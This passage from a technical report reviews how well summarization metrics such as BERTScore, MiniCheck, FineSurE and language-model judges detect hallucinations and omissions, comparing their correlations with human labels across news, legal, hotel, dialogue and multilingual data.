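Neither of these studies scored summaries with BERTScore, SBERT, SUPERT or COMET. A fair test of the four would take summaries by recent language models, make one factual correction and one harmless rewrite of each, and count how often the correction changes the score more than the rewrite does.

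## Methods that score unsupported and missing content separately

BERTScore, SBERT, SUPERT and COMET all measure how well a summary matches another text, so their scores tend to mix hallucinations with omissions. Other methods look for the two faults in separate steps. They look for hallucinations by checking each statement in the summary against the source, and for omissions by checking which facts from a list of important ones appear in the summary. These methods show roughly how much improvement over the similarity metrics is possible. But researchers have to test them against human labels too, and those labels contain many mistakes.

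### How an entailment checker reaches a verdict

MiniCheck is a small entailment checker that Harary, Hirsch and colleagues still considered the best of its size in 2025 (*PrefixNLI*). *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes three versions, the most accurate of which is a Flan-T5 language model with 770 million parameters. Checking a summary with it takes four steps.

1. Split the summary into sentences and treat each one as a claim, c.
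2. Find the evidence. For a summary this is the source, but a claim can also have several candidate documents, D₁, D₂ and so on.
3. Judge support. The model reads a document and a claim together and gives a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the document supports the claim and M(D, c) = 1. Otherwise M(D, c) = 0.
4. Aggregate. The claim's label is maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c), so one supporting document is enough.

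The checker doesn't distinguish contradictions from claims the source doesn't mention, so it should mark both "nine months" and an invented tunnel as unsupported.

These steps give one label per sentence. The score for a whole summary can be either the lowest label, so that a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful, or the average. If the nine-months summary also included the bakery sentence, the lowest label would be 0 and the average 1/2.

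The third step is the hardest, because a sentence can contain several facts and the evidence for them may be scattered. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a guest on a news program says airlines will blame the weather and labor problems, calling both beyond their control. Another guest accepts this for the weather but not for labor. The summary reports the airlines' argument and adds "but experts disagree", which is on topic but wrong about the weather.

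The model was trained to handle such cases using documents GPT-4 wrote, in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences taken together. If the claim is that the bridge will close for six months, one sentence might give March 1 as the closing date and the other September 1 as the reopening date. GPT-4 then rewrote the document without one of the two sentences. The claim is no longer supported, but most of the wording still matches, so word overlap does little to distinguish the two versions. More examples came from removing sentences from real documents. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and another 21,000 came from an existing entailment dataset.

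Many methods also split each sentence into atomic facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. Tang and colleagues found no clear benefit from this splitting. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6% and MiniCheck's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, while the cost grew two- to fourfold.

### Accuracy and cost, 2024 to 2026

Those percentages are balanced accuracy scores averaged over LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues built from ten sets of human-labeled claims, including news summaries, dialogue summaries and answers to questions. MiniCheck came close to GPT-4 and beat AlignScore, the best earlier checker, which reached 70.4%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 in computing time with MiniCheck and $107 in fees with GPT-4, or $212 with atomic facts.

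The benchmark now has eleven sets. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters at 77.4%, about level with Qwen3-32B (77.6%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2%). The highest published average as of mid-November 2026 was 79.5%, in Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026). Their system asks two or three commercial models about each part of a claim and combines the answers with a fixed rule. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its predictions. A single model, nimble-v4-max, scored less than 0.1 points lower, well within the margin of error of about one point.

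Progress on news summaries has been slower than these averages suggest. In 2024, MiniCheck scored 69.9% on the CNN/DailyMail part of the benchmark. The six single models with the best overall averages in November 2026 scored between 63.9% and 67.8% there. GauntletScore reached 76.5%, partly because it also checks summaries one sentence at a time. It correctly judged 15 summaries that one of its component models got wrong when used alone, and eight of these corrections came from the sentence-level checks.

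Even a score of 76.5% would leave an editor with a lot to check. This part of the benchmark has 501 supported and 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore flagged 33 of the unsupported summaries and missed 24. It also flagged 25 supported ones, so 25 of its 58 warnings were false. The proportion of unsupported summaries, about 10%, is realistic. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 summarization leaderboard that lists hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models of four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google. Because the benchmark has only 57 unsupported summaries, the 95% interval for the score is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

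Hobbs and Hinson describe a 2026 preprint by Onofri and Di Pietro in which a panel of ten small open models came within about 2.9 points of a leading model, at about 1/64 of the price.

### FineSurE: three scores from two tasks

An entailment checker can't detect omissions, so it would pass the bare-vote summary. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) adds a second task to cover omissions. A prompted language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, does both tasks.

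- **Fact checking.** The model reads the source and the summary and assigns each summary sentence to one of nine categories. These are "no error", seven kinds of error, such as a wrong name or content from outside the source, and "other error".
- **Key-fact alignment.** The model reads the summary and a list of key facts. It decides whether each fact follows from the summary and, if so, from which sentences.

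The three scores are faithfulness, the share of summary sentences without errors; completeness, the share of key facts that the summary covers; and conciseness, the share of summary sentences that match a key fact. MSumBench later adopted the same scores.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria. Two sentences contain errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary includes three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences match a key fact, so conciseness is 66%, rounded down. The sentence that doesn't match is presumably the one about a prince who promised pilots a free Bentley. Because two of the three sentences contain errors and two are relevant, at least one must be both relevant and wrong.

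A single similarity score for the bridge story would hide such differences. Suppose the story's five facts (the four key facts and the bakery) have vectors at right angles, as in the earlier whole-text embedding arithmetic, and "six months" and "nine months" have a cosine of 0.8. For the last three columns, suppose also that the model makes no mistakes.

| Summary | Cosine with source | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
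|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.89 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves out the length, adds the bakery sentence | 0.89 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Nine months | 0.85 | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Leaves out the length | 0.77 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The first two summaries have the same cosine, although the second omits something important and digresses. The summary with the false number also gets a higher cosine than the one that leaves the number out.

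The nine-months summary drops to 0% because the score counts whole sentences. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) instead counts the individual facts in a summary, which would give this one 75%.

Completeness and conciseness also depend on who decides what the key facts are. Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people. When no such list is available, they have GPT-4 extract up to 16 facts from a reference summary, so the two scores then measure agreement with whoever wrote the reference. FFCI's focus and coverage scores have the same limitation.

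### BERTScore and FineSurE on the same labels

Song and colleagues tested faithfulness on FRANK, and completeness and conciseness on REALSumm, which has human-written key facts. They compared FineSurE with older metrics and with G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to rate a whole summary on a scale. SummaC checks entailment between pairs of sentences, and QAFactEval generates and answers questions. The table gives Pearson correlations for single summaries.

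| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.324 | 0.484 | 0.387 |
| BERTScore | 0.008 | 0.455 | 0.416 |
| SummaC | 0.828 | – | – |
| QAFactEval | 0.841 | – | – |
| G-Eval | 0.841 | 0.314 | 0.314 |
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.833 | 0.688 | 0.505 |
| FineSurE, GPT-4 key facts | – | 0.571 | 0.438 |

BERTScore is useless for judging faithfulness here but respectable on completeness and conciseness, where it beats G-Eval. That comparison is unfair to G-Eval because Song and colleagues used its ratings of coherence and relevance to stand in for those two criteria. Rewriting G-Eval's instructions to cover completeness and conciseness didn't help, but giving it the human key facts raised its correlations to 0.546 and 0.453. FineSurE's advantage therefore comes more from the list of key facts than from how it counts matches.

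The human key facts were also used to produce the REALSumm labels, so FineSurE is given part of the information it is tested against. With key facts from GPT-4 instead, its lead over BERTScore shrinks to 0.116 on completeness and 0.022 on conciseness.

On faithfulness, FineSurE does no better than SummaC or QAFactEval, which need no large language model. All the correlations above 0.8 are probably inflated, because a method can raise its correlation on FRANK, as on the test set for SBERTScore, just by telling CNN/DailyMail summaries from XSum ones. FineSurE does have the practical advantage of showing which sentence is wrong. GPT-4's decisions about single sentences had a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, but it identified the right kind of error only 42% of the time.

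### Language models as judges in newer benchmarks

In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected sentence and key-fact labels for 2,025 summaries of nine kinds of text. Large language models wrote most of the summaries, and the team chose sources that had led at least one model to hallucinate. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents MSumBench, which has similar labels for six kinds of text. Neither study tested BERTScore. The table shows Pearson correlations with human scores for single summaries. For UniSumEval, the correlations are averages over the nine kinds of text, and G-Eval has prompts adapted to each criterion.

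| Benchmark | Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSumEval | MiniCheck | 0.18 | – | – |
| UniSumEval | AlignScore | 0.22 | – | – |
| UniSumEval | Adapted G-Eval | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| MSumBench, English | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| MSumBench, English | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| MSumBench, English | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

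GPT-4o is the best judge of completeness and Qwen is the best judge of faithfulness, so a team might reasonably use a different model for each.

Completeness seems to be the easiest criterion for a judge. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, the study of meeting minutes, a language-model judge agreed with the two annotators at 0.71 and 0.76 on completeness, close to the annotators' agreement with each other. Its agreement with them on conciseness and faithfulness was only 0.57 to 0.63.

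MiniCheck came close to GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact, so its correlation of only 0.18 on UniSumEval is surprising. UniSumEval's sources are unusually difficult, but Lee and colleagues' labeling method may also have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. Annotators saw a language model's verdict on each sentence before labeling it. This raised agreement among them from 0.28 to 0.55, and showing them the model's reasoning as well raised it to 0.63.

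Lee and colleagues say that the annotators didn't accept the model's verdicts blindly, since they overruled 19% of the errors it flagged. But when Min and colleagues had two experts relabel 624 of the sentences, the original labels had a balanced accuracy of only 80% against the experts' labels. In 95% of the wrong labels, the annotators had accepted the model's verdict. The language-model judges in the table may look better than they are, because the labels contain some of the mistakes such models make.

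For MSumBench, Min and colleagues showed annotators one argument that a summary sentence was faithful and another that it wasn't, followed by a third model's assessment of both. Experts found the resulting labels 93% accurate. Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the arguments, but its own faithfulness judgements had the lowest correlation with the labels of the four models tested, at 0.55. This is some evidence that the annotators weren't simply copying it.

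### False alarms, missed errors and misleading labels

Two checkers with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson used three commercial models as checkers, two fast ones and a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the fast models accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught 67% of the unsupported ones. The frontier model accepted 80% of the supported claims and caught 80% of the unsupported ones. An editor who wants few false alarms would prefer the fast models, while someone checking drug doses would prefer the stricter frontier model.

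Hobbs and Hinson included a rule for numbers, which might catch "nine months". Across the 29,320 test claims, it caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones, so most of its warnings were wrong. Because unsupported claims were much rarer than supported ones, the rule did not necessarily lower balanced accuracy.

Faithful paraphrases are another common cause of false alarms. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five recent factuality metrics on 11 datasets. The metrics often disagreed with one another and were biased against texts that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant parts of the source. GauntletScore has the same problem on XSum, where it rejected 35% of the supported summaries.

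Language-model judges can also respond to things unrelated to the summary. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave language models pairs of summaries, one by another language model and one by an older extractive system. They changed only the labels, which were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced by a meaningless official-looking badge. The judges' choices and explanations both shifted with the labels, which Tapwal and colleagues call rationalization bias. Cues of verbosity or confidence could sway a judge even when the two summaries were identical.

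Their remedy is to have the judge first write notes on each criterion, quoting the source, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels. Hiding who wrote each summary is simpler, but it may not be enough if a model recognizes its own style. In the study by Min and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.

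### People overlook single errors in mostly correct summaries

Most faithfulness datasets have only one human label for each summary. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule. They had five open language models label every sentence in four datasets, then compared the human label for each summary with the minimum and the average of its sentence labels. If annotators followed the rule, the minimum should match their labels better than the average does.

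The average matched better than the minimum for all five models on two datasets and for three of the five on the other two. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. On CNN/DailyMail summaries the gap was much smaller, 0.41 against 0.39.

Another possible explanation is that the models make mistakes, since one false alarm is enough to lower the minimum to 0. Zhang, Feng and Zhou calculated how high the models' error rates would have to be to explain the result. They then had a person label 492 sentences, and all five models' error rates were below that level.

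In some summaries that people had accepted, all five models flagged the same sentence. A reviewer checked 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. Such summaries made up 40% of the accepted ones in one dataset but only 2% in the CNN/DailyMail set. Some of the errors in HaluEval were website text left in the original reference summaries, which reflects poor data more than human judgement.

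The annotators' tendency to overlook single false sentences should favor BERTScore precision and SentSim, because both average over a whole summary. A strict checker that rejects a summary for one false sentence will lose points whenever the annotators missed that sentence.

Researchers have found mistakes in LLM-AggreFact's labels too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels and set aside ambiguous cases in a sample of several benchmarks. In the part from AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the two classes went from 47 items each to 62 and 21, so at least 15 items must have changed class.

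### The highest score a perfect metric could get

Labelling errors limit how high any metric can score. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 summaries are faithful and 100 are not, and that annotators wrongly reject 5% of the faithful ones and overlook 20% of the unfaithful ones. They will then label 875 summaries faithful, 855 of them correctly, and 125 unfaithful, 80 of them correctly. A checker that never made a mistake would agree with 855/875 = 97.7% of the "faithful" labels and 80/125 = 64% of the "unfaithful" ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. The error rates here are invented, but they show that a leaderboard score of about 80% doesn't necessarily mean that a checker gets one case in five wrong.

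A metric's correlation with human scores has a similar ceiling. If two equally reliable raters make independent errors and their scores correlate at r, even a perfect metric can't be expected to correlate with either rater at more than √r, which is about 0.77 when r = 0.6. Averaging several raters' scores raises the limit because their errors partly cancel out.

Raters' errors aren't independent, however, if all the raters see the same suggestion from a language model. Their agreement then rises even when the suggestion is wrong, as it often was in UniSumEval, and the calculated ceiling is too high. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the suggestions can score higher than a perfect metric.

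## Results on other kinds of text

Most of the correlations so far come from English news, and a metric that agrees with people there may not agree with them on hotel descriptions or court judgments. Agreement differs even within news, between CNN/DailyMail, where summaries mostly copy the article, and XSum, where they reword it. Many of the studies below also test only faithfulness, so their results don't show whether a metric detects omissions.

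### Copied and reworded news

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov had three annotators check every sentence of 2,250 summaries by older systems. The annotators found factual errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones.

Three studies from 2020 to 2022 compared BERTScore with entailment checkers as measures of faithfulness in such summaries. Maynez and colleagues computed BERTScore against references, and the other two studies computed BERTScore's precision against the source. *TRUE* (2022), which tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets, reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

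| Study and measure | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, XSum | Entailment, CNN/DailyMail | Entailment, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, Spearman | – | 0.19 | – | 0.43 |
| FRANK, partial Pearson | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| FRANK, partial Spearman | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| *TRUE*, AUC on the QAGS summaries | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

BERTScore performs worse on XSum in every comparison, and no better than guessing in the last row. About 48% of the QAGS summaries in each collection are faithful, so a difference in error rates can't explain the drop.

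How well entailment handles the change of text depends on the model. The checker in the FRANK rows is FactCC, which learned from artificial errors in CNN/DailyMail articles. On XSum, its Pearson correlation drops almost to zero, although its Spearman correlation holds up better. In *TRUE*, FactCC's AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.65. The entailment model in the last row, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, does equally well on both collections. A much smaller T5 averaged 4.7 points less (on a scale of 100) over the study's datasets, while switching to a smaller model lowered BERTScore's average by only 1.3 points.

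Pagnoni and colleagues also left out one class of error at a time and measured how each metric's correlation changed. Most of BERTScore's correlation came from statements that readers couldn't verify in the article. It was weak on wrong names, relations and circumstances, the group that would include "nine months". BERTScore does worse on XSum even though statements from outside the article are especially common there, which suggests that rewording hides even the errors it is best at finding.

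Maynez and colleagues point out that a summary consisting of the article's first sentence always passes an entailment test, even if that sentence is unimportant. They recommend using entailment together with a reference-based metric. When they used entailment to choose among four systems' summaries of each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9.

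### When every word comes from the source

A summary can mislead even when every sentence is copied from the source. Suppose a news story about a bridge closure reads, "The mayor opposed the closure. The council leader supported it. He said the repairs were overdue." A summary that copies only the first and third sentences attributes the council leader's remark to the mayor.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such problems in 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from CNN/DailyMail articles. They found at least one in 30.3% of the summaries. Most were pronouns or linking words that had lost their context, such as a "But" at the start of a summary. Only 3.9% of the summaries had a pronoun or similar phrase that pointed to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false link between statements.

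Of the five existing metrics tested, BERTScore precision correlated best with the total number of problems, at 0.37, compared with 0.11 for FactCC and 0.05 for DAE. BERTScore probably did better because a copied word no longer matches its original perfectly once the surrounding sentences have changed. But this total covers much more than hallucination. BERTScore's correlation was only 0.08 for pronouns that pointed to the wrong thing and 0.18 for false links. It did better on missing context, which makes a summary confusing but not necessarily false.

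### Hotel highlights

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood tested metrics on highlights, short advertising texts that language models had written from hotel descriptions. The study tests only for unsupported content, such as a promise of views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Omission hardly applies, because each highlight is one of about ten and covers only one or two features.

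The main test used 120 pairs of a description and a highlight. Thirty people judged each pair, but the researchers discarded everyone who missed a very prominent hallucination planted as an attention check, which left 19 to 22 valid judgements per pair. Each highlight's human score is the percentage of the remaining people who saw an error in it, so doubtful cases score near the middle. These are the Spearman correlations, with signs set so that higher is better.

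| Method | Correlation with perceived error |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| Cosine similarity of LaBSE sentence embeddings | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

The top three are too close to rank, because a correlation of 0.60 from 120 items has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.70 by the usual approximation. The gap between the top three and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance.

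Schmidtová and her co-authors explain that a highlight and its description always share a topic, which keeps the similarity of their embeddings high even when the highlight contains a small unsupported detail. This also applied to LaBSE. In the full results, four other sentence-embedding scores, including one from a model trained to notice negation, all had correlations between −0.04 and 0.04. This is some of the clearest evidence against using SBERT-style similarity to find hallucinations outside news.

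Word overlap probably does well because a highlight that invents a pool or terrace usually contains a word that the description lacks. Word overlap would miss a highlight that calls a hotel pet-friendly when the description says it is not. The choice of entailment model again matters a lot. The older of the two gave nearly every highlight a score close to 0 or 1, and these scores had little relation to human judgement.

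For the study's second set of labels, crowd workers marked the exact words that were wrong. The metrics that had done well on the first set correlated much less with these labels. Even the newer entailment model reached a correlation of only 0.22 for the presence of any error. Poor labels are a likely cause. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that workers marked details as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description.

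Three language models also marked errors in the same way. GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons. On the shorter descriptions it marked 298, while one group of human annotators marked 144 and another marked 161. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini marked very few, but these were accurate. Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution of errors but marked too few details as impossible to check. Asking the models to be more lenient and giving them an example of a correct highlight made them mark more errors.

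The researchers conclude that language models aren't yet reliable judges for this task. However, they measured the models' agreement with the same crowd labels that they consider poor. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check that most of the workers failed. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the result is a reason to test a judge before using it, but little evidence of how a current one would perform.

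### Dialogue and text written from data

Removing the reference often helps, but not for every kind of text. In *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared three reference-free metrics with five reference-based ones on eight datasets. They tested coherence, consistency and fluency, but not relevance. The table shows Spearman correlations with consistency for two of the reference-free metrics and for BERTScore. UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality.

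| Dataset | UniEval | BARTScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.618 | 0.680 | 0.507 |
| QAGS, XSum | 0.387 | 0.159 | −0.057 |
| SummEval | 0.435 | 0.334 | 0.200 |
| Sentences written from hotel data | 0.196 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| Sentences written from restaurant data | 0.213 | 0.254 | 0.184 |

XSum is hard for the reference-free metrics too. BARTScore's correlation with human judgement falls by more than three quarters there, and UniEval's by more than a third. The reference-free metrics have no advantage over BERTScore on sentences written from hotel data.

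The 0.507 for BERTScore is suspicious because Sheng and colleagues list it as reference-based, but Son and colleagues found almost no correlation between reference-based BERTScore and the same QAGS ratings. When Son and colleagues computed BERTScore against the source articles instead, their results were much closer to 0.507. Sheng and colleagues reused another team's data, so the "references" for this set may have been the articles themselves.

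For dialogue, Sheng and colleagues tested coherence and fluency but not consistency. BERTScore's correlations with coherence were 0.260 and 0.309 on two sets of conversations, compared with 0.006 and 0.046 for BARTScore. UniEval did better than BARTScore, at 0.221 and 0.380. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a conversation allows too many good replies for the model behind a reference-free metric to cover them all.

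Three datasets in *TRUE* test faithfulness in dialogue, where a reply should agree with a given passage of text. On one of them, BEGIN, BERTScore had the highest AUC, at 0.88, and simple word overlap reached 0.86. Supported replies in BEGIN shared many more words with the passage than unsupported ones did. On the other two datasets, BERTScore's AUC fell to 0.70 and 0.64. So a matching metric can work well outside summarization when unsupported content also looks different from the source. On Reddit posts, which are also conversational, neither version of COMET was much use for judging accuracy.

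Sheng and colleagues tested whether metrics do better on weak systems or strong ones. For each system, they calculated the average human score and each metric's correlation with human scores on that system's outputs alone. They then correlated these two numbers across systems. This correlation was negative for every reference-free metric and for BERTScore, so their scores matched human scores less closely for better systems. The metrics can detect bad text but do not rank good text reliably, and current models write mostly good text.

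### Combining metrics

Combining metrics might make the scores more dependable if the metrics fail on different texts. *TRUE* averaged the scores of two entailment-based metrics and a question-answering one. The average AUC for faithfulness over nine datasets rose from 0.815 for the best single metric to 0.860 for the combination. In most cases where the combination corrected an error by at least one of the three metrics, the other two had been right. But on the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, the large entailment model alone did slightly better than the combination, with an AUC of 0.779 against 0.766.

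In December 2025, Malin and colleagues trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to combine metrics. It learns a separate curve for each metric from human ratings and adds up the results, so each metric's contribution is visible. They applied it to the chat summaries described earlier and to three question-answering tasks. They assessed only faithfulness, and the table shows correlations with human ratings.

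| Task | BERTScore | Best single metric | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.502 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.378 | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.272 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Chat summaries | 0.221 | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The combination did best on all four tasks, but for summaries the gain was a negligible 0.003. The large gain for long answers is also uncertain, because each task had only 100 human judgements and Malin and colleagues tested the combination on a held-out part of them.

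BERTScore's correlation with human judgement is less than half as high for summaries as for short answers. A language-model judge was the best single metric on three of the tasks, but for questions about a conversation, the best was a simple check of whether the response contained the correct answer. In the question-answering tasks, people judged whether each response agreed with a reference answer, even if that answer was out of date, so "faithful" there doesn't mean supported by a source.

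The weights also changed from task to task. Metrics that compare graphs of the entities and relations in two texts made up 43% of the combination for summaries, although none of them alone had a correlation above 0.17 with the ratings. For questions about a conversation, metrics based on shared words had the largest weight. A team using this method on a new kind of text would therefore need to collect ratings and retrain it, whereas plain averaging needs no ratings.

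### Several sources at once

SUPERT was designed for multi-document summaries, where reference-free metrics disagree with one another. *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation* (Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi, 2022) reports system-level correlations between 16 metrics, including SUPERT and BERTScore, on three multi-document collections containing news stories, peer reviews of scientific papers, and tweets. It uses CNN/DailyMail and the SAMSum chat conversations for comparison.

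Most of the reference-free metrics correlated strongly with one another on the single-document collections but showed little or no correlation on the multi-document ones, and correlation was weakest on the peer reviews. Ridenour and colleagues think the variety of the sources caused this. Reviewers of one paper can contradict each other, so a summary that matches one review may conflict with another. The reference-based metrics correlated with one another on all three collections.

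The study has no human ratings, so it doesn't test faithfulness or relevance and can't show which metrics are right. It does limit how many of them can be. If metrics A and B have a Pearson correlation of zero with each other, their correlations with any set of human ratings H must satisfy

r(A,H)² + r(B,H)² ≤ 1,

so they can't both exceed 0.71. Nor do metrics have to agree to be useful, since SUPERT was built for relevance and ESTIME for consistency. Their agreement on single documents may come partly from a shared preference for copying.

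The apparent lack of correlation may also hide some moderate correlations. Ridenour and colleagues show only statistically significant results, and they list ten summarization models. With ten systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant.

### Legal, medical and meeting summaries

Separate ratings of hallucination and omission matter most in specialist fields, and some recent studies collect them. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), law experts scored summaries of Indian court judgments separately for preserving important information and for factual consistency. They had to explain any score of 3 or less out of 5.

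*Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) comes closest to testing BERTScore on legal text. People sorted the content of summaries into classes, some meant to capture the same things as recall and precision. The recall scores of BERTScore and ROUGE had low to medium correlations with the classes for covered content, and their precision scores had medium correlations with the class for extra content. By the convention the study follows, "medium" means roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

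The metrics also understated how much the newer systems had improved. The average scores of the generative models and the baseline differed by only about 0.04, while the classes assigned by humans differed much more. The study attributes this to false matches and missed matches. It calls hallucinations a serious problem for legal summaries, and looks at whether models invent fewer legal references when the real ones are marked in the source.

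The comparison text is itself a problem for hospital discharge summaries, because less than half of a patient's notes are represented in the discharge summary, as *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) notes. The researchers judged ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore to be of little use for this task, and ran the usual metrics on real discharge summaries and their source notes to show this. They relied on a clinical informatics fellow and a medical student to evaluate their system's output. They didn't measure how well the metrics correlate with either hallucination or poor relevance.

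Meeting summaries have the most suitable labels. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) describes QMSum Mistake, a dataset that marks eight types of error. Hallucination, omission and irrelevance, the three faults this report covers, are separate types. Agreement among annotators was high, at 0.82 for hallucination and 0.83 for omission, where 1 is perfect.

*What's under the hood* (2024) tested metrics against error labels of this kind, which experts gave to meeting summaries by LED, an older model. No metric correlated highly with every type of error. Hallucinations, repetition and wrong references to people or things were among the errors that metrics detected least often. According to the study, this is because a summary with such an error can still closely match the reference in wording and meaning, as the nine-months summary does.

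### Long documents

Because most metrics can't process a whole court judgment or short story at once, Mujahid and colleagues scored each summary sentence against only the source passages closest to it. They took the highest score for each sentence and averaged these to score the summary.

Taking the highest score across passages can penalise a true sentence that combines facts from distant parts of the document, because no single passage supports all of it. Mujahid and colleagues tried including more of the text around each passage. This made scores more stable in some fields, but no metric was consistently reliable.

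Summary sentences that overlapped in meaning with much of the source, measured by their average similarity to all its sentences, were harder to check with the metrics. In a 40-page report on a bridge, "the repairs proved difficult" would probably be such a sentence, while "repairs cost $4 million" could be checked against one line. Scores may therefore be least trustworthy for the sentences that do most to condense a long document.

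*TRUE* found a similar problem at much shorter lengths. Its three best faithfulness metrics got worse once the source was longer than about 200 words, although the large entailment model still had an AUC above 0.82 on sources of more than 500 words. The test pooled several tasks, so the longer sources may also have been harder for other reasons.

Length also affects relevance metrics. On the long government reports in GovReport, one source-based relevance metric tended to fall as human ratings of consistency rose. But human ratings for long documents are scarce. Mujahid and colleagues name only two such datasets with human labels for factual accuracy, LongSciVerify and LongEval, and their own stress test used neither.

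## Results in languages other than English

All four metrics can score summaries in any language their embedding models cover, but human ratings to test them against are harder to find. Most ratings outside English concern relevance, and the studies use different news sources, summarizers and instructions. If a metric matches human ratings better in German than in Russian, these differences may be the reason, rather than the language.

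### Focus and coverage in eight languages

Koto and colleagues (2021) tested 19 metrics in English and seven other languages. For each language, two older systems summarized 135 news articles, and three crowd workers rated how much information each summary shared with the reference. Every batch of 100 pairs included five unrelated pairs, which should score 0, and five nearly identical ones, which should score 100. Koto and colleagues kept only the ratings from workers who passed at least seven of these ten checks.

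The table shows Pearson correlations for single summaries. BERTScore uses multilingual BERT here, and both metrics use precision for focus and recall for coverage. The last column shows how closely the human ratings of focus and coverage correlated.

| Language | BERTScore, focus | ROUGE-1, focus | BERTScore, coverage | ROUGE-1, coverage | Human focus with human coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
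| English | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Indonesian | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| French | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Turkish | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Russian | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

BERTScore with multilingual BERT did well in every language, and Koto and colleagues recommend it for all of them. BERT models trained on a single language were barely better on average. However, BERTScore's average lead over ROUGE-1 is only 0.04, and some of it may come from tuning, because Koto and colleagues chose BERTScore's layers by their correlation with these same ratings and left the other metrics at their default settings. Despite this tuning, MoverScore with the same language model measured focus better than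 BERTScore in French (0.78), Russian (0.60) and Spanish (0.67).

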